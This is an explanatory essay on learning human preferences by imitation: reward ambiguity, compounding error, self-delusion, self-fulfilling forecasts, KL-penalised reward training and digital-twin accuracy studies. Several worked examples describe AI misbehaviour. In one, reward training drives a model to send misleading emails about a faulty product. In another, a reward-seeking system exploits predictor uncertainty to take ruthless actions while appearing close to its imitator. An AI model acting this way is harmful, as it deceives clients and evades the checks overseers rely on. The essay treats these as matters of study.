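| Planner | Reward function | What the late invoices would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, but tends to procrastinate | She wants the firm to be paid on time | They are mistakes |
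| Takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice in fact does, 0 for anything else | They are exactly what she wants |
| Takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice in fact does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
| Acts as Alice does regardless of the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| The planner from the top row, turned upside down | The opposite of what she wants in the top row | Almost everything she does well is a mistake |

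All the pairs in the table produce the same behaviour in every situation, so observing behaviour in new environments can't distinguish them. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result, because they fix the planner in advance by assuming the logistic rule.

All the rows except the top one seem contrived. Scientists usually deal with contrived theories by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that fits Alice contains her whole policy, because applying the planner to the reward function yields it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. The second, third and fourth rows are among the shortest because they add little more than a short instruction to the policy. The top row also has to specify which of Alice's actions are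 mistakes and how serious each one is. The bottom row is almost exactly as long as the top row, since it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived pairs are short in any reasonable programming language, but they give only informal arguments for their conjecture that the sensible pair is longer.

They illustrate the problem with a poker player, also called Alice. She holds a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. He bets very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he will win. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action.

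In practice, watching her in other games would settle what she wants, for instance when she knows what Bob is holding. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that anyone who draws this conclusion is already assuming a great deal about how people pursue their aims. They call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and don't follow from observations. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. The shared assumptions let people infer each other's preferences in everyday life, but a system could not discover those assumptions just by watching.

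Another way to learn what Alice prefers is to ask her. She often writes "sorry, I should have sent this last week" when an invoice finally goes out, which seems to confirm that the delay was a mistake. But writing an apology is also an action, and it is evidence about her goals only if people usually mean their apologies. People's views of their own choices can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some subjects changed their minds about which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. In surveys, changing the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

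Looking inside the person's brain might also help. If the poker player's brain ran a program that calculated the odds from her cards and called when her chance of winning was above one half, we would naturally conclude that she wanted to win. If the program instead judged Bob's manner and called when her chance was below one half, she would seem to want Bob to win. This requires knowing what the parts of the program represent, which is hard for artificial networks and harder for brains. A network that reproduces her play perfectly might likewise use either program, or neither.

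Most research assumes a simple, roughly accurate model of how people turn preferences into behaviour, but the model's errors can distort the conclusions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit either perfect optimality or the logistic rule. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the true relationship between preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model. If Alice puts off invoices week after week, a method that expects only random slips will conclude that she likes them to be late.

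### Preferences that never show in behaviour

Even a system with the right planner would lack direct evidence of most of a person's preferences, because most of them never affect what the person does. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so a system that watched him all his life would have no direct evidence of this preference. The problem grows with how much a system can affect. Software that chooses songs needs to know only a listener's taste in music, but a system that could affect almost anything would need to know how people feel about events that have never happened.

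His solution is to infer some preferences from others. He doesn't know the French president's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because scorpions threaten health and almost everyone values health. On his account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to someone and vaccination cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. The protection is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If a sore arm is worth −1, getting vaccinated is worth 7.

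An ordinary utility function records that getting the vaccine has a value of 7, but not why. Predicting preferences in new situations requires knowing the reason. If the vaccine turned out not to work, the value of getting it would fall to −1, but someone who knew only the 7 could not tell. Similarly, someone who knew that Alice phones unhappy clients to keep their business could make a reasonable guess about whether she would offer them a refund, even without having seen her do so.

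This narrows the gaps in the records but depends on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It treats people as broadly rational and requires some idea of what they believe. As de Font-Reaulx notes, a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. He also doubts that data from other people can fill the gaps alone. Such data works for recommending music, but many preferences depend on a person's particular circumstances, and unprecedented events have no earlier cases to learn from.

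A predictor trained on many people and then on Alice would fill gaps in what it learned about her with patterns from the others. If people who telephone unhappy clients also tend to offer refunds, and Alice telephones hers, it would predict that she is likely to offer refunds too. It might well be right, but it would have inferred that preference from other people's behaviour.

### Copying without a utility function

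Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises only once the observer can predict everything the person does, so it doesn't affect a system that only has to act as Alice would. Skalse and colleagues give a general test, under which ambiguity is harmless if all the functions that fit the data lead to the same result for the intended purpose. If the purpose is to copy Alice, the ambiguity in the table is harmless, because every pair leads to the invoices being sent late. A firm that wanted the system to serve Alice's goals better than she does would have to choose one pair. If the firm chose wrongly, the system might pursue the opposite of what she wants.

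A perfect copy therefore needs only the right probability for each action in each situation, which is what training on the logarithmic loss aims to produce. It doesn't need a utility function. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly believe smoking is harmless. A copy doesn't face this question, since it would light the cigarette whatever the answer.

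porby's claim about a perfect predictor of one human survives these results in a weakened form. Any utility function that describes Alice also describes her perfect predictor, but so do all the contrived ones, and behaviour alone doesn't favour the sensible description for either of them. The second row of the table is especially interesting here. As an account of Alice, it is absurd to say that she wants only to do whatever she in fact does. As an account of a system trained to match her, it is quite natural, and it is close to the utility function over outputs that porby attributes to predictors. So two observers could agree about every email the system will ever send and still have reason to describe the person and the system differently, because of how each came to behave as it does.

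Real predictors have limited records, so something like a utility function is useful to them. In the example with 100 options, a network that learned one number for each option could predict choices between thousands of pairs it had never seen. In situations very different from those in the records, a predictor may also have to reason from ends to means much as Alice does. How closely the goals in this reasoning would match hers depends on which choices the records contain, as with the refunds.

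When a person's choices go in a circle, a model can learn to copy them, but it can't infer a utility function that fits them, because none exists. For example, Alice's choices can go in a circle if she compares suppliers two at a time on price, speed and quality, and picks whichever is better on two of the three.

| | Supplier a | Supplier b | Supplier c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Best | Middle | Worst |
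| Speed | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Quality | Middle | Worst | Best |

A buyer is choosing between three suppliers, a, b and c. She picks a over b because a is better on price and quality, b over c because b is better on price and speed, and c over a because c is better on speed and quality. Each choice follows a reasonable rule, but together they violate transitivity, so no utility function over the suppliers fits them.

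If she slips 10% of the time, the logistic model would need each of the three utility differences to be 2.2. They would then add up to 6.6, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best the model can do is give all three suppliers the same utility and predict 50% for every choice, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that only copies her choices learns three frequencies of 90% and has a loss of 0.33.

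The copy has picked up Alice's way of choosing, but not an overall ranking of suppliers, because she doesn't have one. porby's conditional preferences or Savage's fuller outcomes could describe that way of choosing, but neither description covers a choice among all three suppliers at once. If the records contain only choices between pairs, the copy has to guess which of the three she would choose.

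### When the person changes course

People's goals also change over time. Participants in an online discussion of goal-directed AI asked what happens when an assistant is trained to imitate a person pursuing goal X and that person later turns to goal Y.

Suppose that the whole time the software was recording, Alice was trying to get her clients to renew. Then the firm decides to close that part of the business, and she starts helping them find other suppliers. A predictor with fixed weights, trained only on her pursuit of renewals, would most likely keep asking for renewals. It would change when she did only if it had learned the process by which she changed her goal. If she learned of the decision by email, and the records show her dropping earlier projects after similar emails, the predictor has evidence that she will change. But if she changed her mind on a walk because she had come to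 think the product was harmful, nothing in its context would indicate the change.

Further training on her new emails, if she is still writing any, can make up for this, though it may take time. If the predictor had 1,000 decisions for renewal and 100 against, and found no cue to tell them apart, it would give her new goal a probability of only about 9%. With a cue as simple as the date, it could learn the change much faster.

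One participant suggested that an assistant that switches from X to Y when the person does was pursuing whatever the person pursued, rather than X itself. It would therefore have less reason to resist the change or gather resources for X than an agent that itself wanted X. The participant was less confident about current imitation methods. A system that encountered a kind of resource absent from its training might acquire it, leave it alone or even destroy it, because the data wouldn't determine how it should extrapolate.

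A predictor that always pursues X and one that follows Alice's changes of mind have the same loss on records in which she never changes her mind. As with the refunds, only a new observation can distinguish them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a way to get such observations. A system acts for a person in one task after another, and whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to keep such surprises few. If Alice were still reading the emails sent in her name, the first request for a renewal after she changed her mind would be such a surprise, and the firm could tell from her correction which of the two predictors it had.

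## What changes when the predictions are carried out as actions

A system that accurately predicts Alice's emails from her own records can drift from what she would write once it sends emails in her name. Every prediction it made from her records followed something she had really written. Once she stops reading the emails it sends, nobody corrects them, and its replies replace hers in the threads it reads next, so an odd reply on Monday becomes part of the context for Tuesday's.

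### How errors compound

Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being one that Alice would never have sent. The chance that 1,000 replies include none of these is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Some of these errors do little harm. But suppose the system promises a client delivery in two days, which Alice never does, and the client hires a crew for that date. The system now has to predict how she would deal with a promise unlike any in her records, and a poor prediction can lead to a situation even less like hers, which engineers call compounding error.

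Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. If the system errs on a fraction ε of steps in familiar situations, and each bad step costs at most 1, the extra cost over T steps is at most about εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of later steps that the error can spoil. With ε at 0.1%, the two extremes compare as follows:

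| Replies in the run | Chance of no error | Expected bad replies if every error stands alone | Expected bad replies if the first error spoils all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 | 368 |

The standard remedy for compounding errors is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The system acts for a while, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the system reached, and engineers add these answers to the data and retrain the system. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains that training on the situations the system reaches can reduce the growth of errors with task length from quadratic to linear.

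This works only if mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure recoverability by the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If Alice could always repair a bad reply with three more replies, a system that erred on 0.1% of the steps it reached would lose at most about three replies in 1,000. If one bad reply could lose the client for good, asking Alice what she would do after a mistake would help much less.

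DAgger also produces evidence about Alice that no amount of watching her would, since it shows how she deals with a promise she would never have made. If asked what she would do next, she might honestly answer that she would tell the client a machine wrote it. The firm would then have to decide whether it wants the model to copy how Alice does her own work or how she corrects a machine's mistakes.

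### When long runs go wrong

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how low the error becomes after a certain number of demonstrations, and their answer is more favourable to behavioural cloning. If a candidate policy differs from Alice's on 0.1% of steps, a record of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of exposing the difference, and a record of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. The chance that five records all miss it is 61% for the shorter records and under 1% for the longer ones. Longer tasks offer more opportunities for error, but their records also contain more evidence about the rule Alice follows.

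Foster and colleagues prove that these effects can cancel when the demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way. If the learner uses the logarithmic loss and one rule governs all the steps, the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the length of the task, provided that the total possible reward stays fixed. If every step adds to the reward, that number grows only linearly with length. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs likewise did not make the copies noticeably worse. Copies that had to close brackets in the right order did get worse with length, because longer strings required a more complicated demonstrator.

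Alice doesn't always respond in the same way. Foster and colleagues show that when a demonstrator's choices vary and every step counts toward the score, the number of demonstrations needed may have to grow with the square of the task's length. Questioning the demonstrator during training does not remove this worst case, but the growth is linear if mistakes are recoverable.

These results also assume that some setting of the network would reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Later research suggests that long runs often go wrong when this assumption fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no available model matches the target, training to predict the next step can select a model whose error over the whole sequence grows with the sequence's length, even when a much better model was available. Any training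 objective that adds up a loss for each step has this limitation. Other methods avoid it in principle, but the paper gives evidence that no efficient method can avoid it entirely. In experiments, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of cloned policies grew strongly with the length of the task, and it also points to a mismatch between learner and expert, rather than a shortage of data, as the cause.

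Alice's office has such a mismatch because some of her replies depend on phone calls that the software never recorded. No network, however large, can reproduce those replies exactly from the threads alone.

The demonstrator's slips also cause trouble if the firm wants the system to behave as Alice would without them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a demonstrator who follows a good policy except on a fraction η of steps, when something else determines the action. It proves that a learner with only recorded behaviour may need a number of demonstrations that grows like (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps. If 1% of steps are slips, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps but about 23,000 for 1,000, because hardly any record that long is free of slips. If the learner can ask even this error-prone demonstrator about the situations it reaches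 itself, the number needed grows only polynomially. A firm that wanted Alice's slips reproduced too would not face this problem.

The type of action also matters. A steering wheel can take any angle, whereas the words in an email come from a finite list, so a copy of Alice's driving will almost never match hers exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances normally die away. Their proof uses two machines that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Any smooth copy of the expert's corrections destabilises one of the machines, and doing nothing would be safe on both but would not imitate the expert.

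Simchowitz and colleagues find that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit compounding error, and that committing to several actions at a time can too. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports the same reduction for a policy that chooses each action from earlier states instead of the current one. The milder results about discrete actions apply to Alice's emails.

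Compounding errors can make the system act against Alice's wishes without giving it wishes of its own. In an unfamiliar thread, any preference its replies seem to show comes from how the network extrapolates.

### Treating its own replies as evidence

A system can also go wrong even when its predictions of Alice are perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure called self-delusion, which arises when the demonstrator knew something that the predictor cannot observe.

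Suppose that before Alice promises delivery on Friday, she telephones the warehouse, and the software doesn't record the call. The product is in stock half the time. When it is, she promises Friday in 90% of cases. When it isn't, she does so in 10%, because a shipment is due. Without the call, the best forecast that she will promise Friday is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The system draws a reply at random from this forecast and happens to promise Friday. The client then asks whether to book fitters for that day. In Alice's own threads, a promise meant that the product was in stock 90% of the time. If she says yes to such a question 95% of the time with stock and 5% without, an accurate predictor of her threads now gives "yes" a probability of

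0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If the system writes "yes", the implied probability that the item is in stock rises to 0.855/0.86, or 99.4%. But nobody has called the warehouse, so the true chance is still 50%. The system's two replies carry no information about the stock, but it treats them as if Alice had written them.

Each of these forecasts is exactly right for threads that Alice wrote, so the system has the lowest possible loss, and training on more of her records wouldn't change the system. Her emails also contain few examples of "I'll check with the warehouse", because she had usually checked before writing.

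Ortega and colleagues trace the mistake to one factor in the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the system observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

- For an action by Alice: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).
- For an action by the system: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) means that something set the action without knowing θ, so the factor P(a | θ), which measures how well the action fits each possible fact, must be removed from the calculation. In the example, the probability of stock and the forecast of "yes" would both stay at 50% after the promise.

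Real evidence may be too weak to undo the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulate an expert at a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's counts each choice as 6-to-1 evidence that the chosen machine is the best, compared with any one of the others. If the machine then fails to pay, that is only 3-to-1 evidence against it, so the imitator still doubles its odds that this machine is the best. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, this imitator ended up mostly playing a wrong machine. An imitator that did not count its own choices as evidence ended up on the best machine in all three.

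The hidden fact can also be one of Alice's intentions. Suppose that in 30% of threads of a certain kind, she has decided to give up on the client after a private talk with her director. A system that doesn't know about these talks may by chance write a cool first reply, later read that reply as a sign that Alice has given up on the client, and stay cool from then on. Across many such threads, it would give up on about 30% of clients, as she does, but they would often be different clients. In a thread where the two differ, the system consistently acts on a preference that someone like Alice might have but that Alice doesn't have in this case.

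To prevent this in training, Ortega and colleagues let the system act, then have an expert who knows the hidden fact show it the right action. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger's advantage disappears as predictions become perfect, while this bias remains even then. They consider it an open problem to learn the correction from records alone, which requires assumptions about what the demonstrator knew. They note that the effect is negligible when the context reveals the hidden fact. Giving the system the warehouse's stock list would fix the problem in the first example, but not in the one about the private talks.

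### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose the firm asks Alice's system how likely each client is to renew, and a manager attends only to clients whose forecast is at least 50%. Clients who receive attention renew 80% of the time, and the others 20% of the time. A forecast of 80% or 20% would then match the renewal rate it produces, with the same average loss of 0.50, so accuracy alone can't determine which forecast the system should give.

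porby's *FAQ* takes up this problem in its twenty-eighth question. porby concedes that if nothing in the training or the context settles how such a prediction should come out, it is free to vary. But porby thinks this will rarely happen, since even a short prompt contains many cues. In an informal test, ChatGPT's answers to one self-referential prompt over eight runs included "mirror" three times and "consistency" twice, and a subtle change to the prompt was enough for it to guess correctly every time. Because different contexts favour different self-consistent answers, porby argues, a predictor would need a strong and uniform bias before it chose harmful ones everywhere.

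That argument is about a predictor with a hidden aim, but a client can lose out even when the predictor has none. If records from before the manager's policy suggest a 45% chance of renewal, the client gets no attention, the chance falls to 20%, and retraining on the results keeps the forecast low. Had the old records suggested 55%, the client would have received attention and the forecast would have settled at 80%. A small difference in old data can therefore greatly change the firm's chance of keeping the client, although the system prefers neither outcome.

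But some self-fulfilling forecasts may be easier to get right than others. If attention raised renewals to 95%, the average loss would be 0.20 on the high forecast and 0.50 on the low one. Training that scored forecasts after the manager had acted on them could then favour whatever made clients more predictable, as in the earlier case of a system scored on the answers to its own emails.

### Choosing the likeliest action

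A predictor gives probabilities, and the operator has to decide how to turn them into one email. Say that when a client asks to bring a deadline forward, Alice agrees 70% of the time, refuses 20% of the time and asks for time 10% of the time. A system that predicts these probabilities and draws from them at random would do each as often as she does. A system that always takes the most likely action would agree every time.

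Engineers can also choose something in between by setting a "temperature" τ, which replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches 100%. At 0.5, Alice's probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2%. In the logistic choice model, this is the same as doubling every difference in utility, so the system acts like someone who ranks the options as Alice does but has stronger feelings about them.

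Whether this makes the system better than Alice depends on why her behaviour varies. If she makes random mistakes, a low temperature removes them. In the earlier example where she picks the right offer 80% of the time, a copy that always took her most likely choice could pick it every time, which would raise its goal-directedness score for renewals from 0.19 to 0.69. It would also avoid the rare, strange replies that can start a chain of compounding errors.

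*Transcendence* (2024) demonstrated the effect in chess. Models trained on games between human players played better at low temperature than the players in those games. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and 10% choose each of six worse ones. A model that always takes the most likely move will play the best one every time. *Transcendence* attributes the gain to the removal of errors and claims no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

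Always taking a person's most likely action filters out their errors only if those errors are scattered, and one person's errors often aren't. Suppose that each day Alice has a 60% chance of putting off an invoice and a 40% chance of sending it, however old it is. A copy that draws from these probabilities takes 2.5 days on average to send it, but a copy that always takes the most likely action never does. Suppose Alice also refuses 20% of early deadlines because she is overworked, and the context doesn't show that she is. The second copy would agree to every early deadline, removing a sensible limit along with her mistakes.

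### Adding a reward

Firms often want a system to do better than the people it imitates, and may train it further with a reward. To keep it from changing too much, engineers subtract a penalty for departing from the imitator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new system's behaviour, where π₀(x) is the imitator's probability for behaviour x and π(x) is the new system's. Training then maximises

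average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β determines how much departures cost. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best solution multiplies the imitator's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

The imitator plays the part of a starting belief, and the reward plays the part of new evidence.

Suppose a product is faulty, and the predictor gives Alice a 99% chance of writing an email that admits it and a 1% chance of writing a misleading one. The misleading email gets a reward of 1 because the client renews, and the honest one gets 0. The chance of a misleading email rises only to 2.7% when β is 1, but to 60% when β is 0.2 and 99.6% when β is 0.1.

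In the logistic model, the logarithms of Alice's probabilities are her utilities, apart from a constant. The formula adds r(x)/β to them, so the resulting choices are those of someone who has all of Alice's utilities and also wants whatever the firm rewards. If β is small enough, the firm's reward outweighs Alice's utilities.

The penalty would still seem to rule out anything Alice would practically never do, because the logarithm becomes very large when π₀(x) is tiny. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this protection is unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which averages over every explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour that it cannot exclude. Such a predictor gives some probability to strange behaviour simply because it is unsure, and a system pursuing reward can exploit that.

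For example, suppose that Alice would take a type of ruthless action in an emergency once in a million opportunities. Her records contain no emergencies, so the predictor assigns a 0.1% probability to her always acting ruthlessly in them. For a plan of ten such actions, the penalty before multiplying by β would be 10 × log(1,000,000), or about 138, if measured against Alice's real policy, but it is only log(1,000), or about 6.9, when measured against the predictor. The first ruthless action accounts for nearly all of that. The predictor then treats the action as Alice's own and assigns a high probability to her being ruthless, so the other nine add almost nothing to the penalty. This is the same self-delusion as before, except that a reward now encourages it.

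The paper's alternative is a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives an action a low probability if any sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrator does. In the example, the explanation that Alice is not ruthless would bring the penalty back to about 138. A pessimistic imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, in which case the system may decline to act and leave the decision to a person. The argument concerns an idealised Bayesian predictor, which ordinary networks only approximate. But it shows that a system can stay close to its imitator, by the usual measure, and still behave very differently from the person.

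Deployed assistants are no longer pure imitators, and no single number measures how much they have changed. In 2023, porby suspected that ChatGPT and Claude 2 had diverged only slightly from an ideal predictor, and thought heavier reinforcement learning with distant rewards would be riskier. The coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues describe shows that later training can make a model's forecasts of other people favour the Assistant's preferences. Such changes could have little effect on the average KL divergence from the original predictor. For example, if faulty products come up in one thread in 1,000, and misleading replies in those threads rise from 1% to 99.6%, the average divergence over all threads is only about 0.005 nats.

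Even when training consists only of imitation, the AI may be imitating another AI rather than a person. Sriraman and colleagues say that one of the main successes of imitation learning is training language models on the outputs of other models that have already undergone reinforcement learning. If Alice's firm fine-tuned such a model on her emails, its guesses about anything her records don't cover could partly reflect behaviour that another model was rewarded for.

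## How well present systems predict individual people

No existing system comes close to porby's predictor of one person in all conditions. Researchers have extensive records of some people doing a single thing, such as playing chess, and a few hours of answers on many topics from other people. The chess records have produced the best predictions of individual choices, but only of choices in chess.

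### Chess players

The chess website Lichess records every move, and some of its members have played tens of thousands of games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built models of 400 players with at least 20,000 games each. They started from Maia, a network that predicts the move a typical player of a given strength would make, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each person's games. They tested each copy on other games by that person, skipping the first ten moves (five per side) because players often repeat their openings. They also tried the method on players with fewer games. The table compares the copies with the version of Maia closest to the player's strength.

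| Games per player | Moves predicted by nearest Maia | Moves predicted by personal copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Most of the accuracy in predicting one player comes from knowing how players of similar strength play in general. Training on several thousand of that person's games adds about two to five points of accuracy, but training on 1,000 makes the predictions worse, probably because the model learns chance patterns in so few games.

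The copies did more than memorize positions from their training games. By the thirtieth move, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in those games, and the copies still outperformed Maia. Results were similar for games from a later month.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also took 100 games by one player and checked which of the 400 copies predicted the most of that player's moves. The player's own copy did so 98% of the time, and 99% when they counted only blunders, meaning moves that lowered the chance of winning by more than 10%. A copy can pass this test even if it predicts its player fairly poorly. If the 100 games contained 3,000 moves by the player, and the player's own copy predicted 55% of them while another copy predicted 50%, the totals would be about 1,650 and 1,500. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 27, so the player's own copy would stand out clearly despite getting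 almost half of the moves wrong.

A player's preferences are harder to infer than their habits. Nearly everyone in a rated game is trying to win, so models of different players differ mainly in habits and weaknesses. Even forty thousand games would provide no evidence about whether the player would mislead a customer.

Later work needs far less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, a system that improved on Maia by over 1.9 points with only 20 games from a player, and by over 2.5 points with at most about 2,500. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) explains that Maia4All first learns from a pool of "prototype" players and then matches each new player to them. When it has only 20 games from someone, much of its model of that person therefore comes from other people.

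The same paper objects that counting correctly predicted moves ignores the natural variability of a person's play. For example, suppose that in a certain position a player makes one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A copy that always plays the more common move will match the player 60% of the time, while a copy that varies as the player does will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though it is the better imitation.

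*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether such models still work against new opponents. Hanna modelled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. He then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method mainly brought the frequencies of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones, and another mainly improved the choice of openings. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the second method's eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. The match was only partial, and the models faced new opponents only in chess.

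### Survey answers

In this research, a digital twin is usually a language model that uses information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour. Its answers matched the person's own 68.85% of the time.

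People don't always repeat their answers, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy divides the system's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with themselves, here 68.85/81.25, or 0.85. Models that received only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71.

A system can earn much of a 0.85 score without any information about the person, so the score doesn't mean that it has captured 85% of what is distinctive about them. In a 2026 revision of the paper, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, predicting the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the most common answer a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The best simulations, which used both the interview and the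 person's other survey answers, were right 72.8% of the time, or 0.92 after normalisation. That is about two thirds of the way from 59.3% to 79.5%.

This is a substantial gain, but the questions are fairly close to what the interviews cover. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four more. Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

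Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours on personality scales, reasoning tests, economic choices and other tasks. The researchers held back 88 questions, mostly from well-known experiments on biases and a study of purchases, and gave each person's other answers to an AI "twin", which predicted the held-back ones. The twins were 71.72% accurate. When people answered the same questions twice, their first answers predicted their second with 81.72% accuracy, so the twins' normalised accuracy, the ratio of the two figures, was 0.88. But the scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so random guessing earns 59.17%. The twins covered 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency.

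### How high accuracy can hide low correlation

Suppose someone asks 100 account managers whether they would rather lose a sale than mislead a customer, and 90 say yes. A predictor that answers yes for everyone is right about 90 of them, but gives no information about who the other ten are. Another predictor answers no for ten managers and is right about five of them. It is wrong about five managers who said yes and five who said no, so it is also right about 90. Its answers have a correlation of 0.44 with the real ones, while the first predictor's have none. If the managers repeat their own answers 95% of the time, both predictors have a normalised accuracy of 0.95.

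Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured both accuracy and correlation. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. The new questions were further from the twins' training questions than those in earlier tests. Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale.

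| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to 14 demographic facts did not significantly change the model's accuracy. It did help the model rank people relative to one another, but only weakly. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model also given their personal answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order.

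Researchers also use "correlation" for two different things. Peng and colleagues correlate predicted and actual answers across many people for one question, while Park and colleagues did so across many questions for one person. The second kind of correlation can be high even if the model cannot tell people apart, because most people agree with some statements and disagree with others. In the revised paper by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if everyone had been given the sample's average scores.

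*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem when models infer personality from what people have written. Many models achieved low average errors by predicting scores close to the average for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only a limited one.

### Choices with money at stake

Most of these tests ask for opinions or self-descriptions. Choices that require giving something up show preferences more directly. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants played five games for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else.

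On a scale from 0 to 1, each person's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. Adding interviews and surveys to a demographic description did not reduce the error. A smaller model fine-tuned on the participants' responses had a lower error, 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake.

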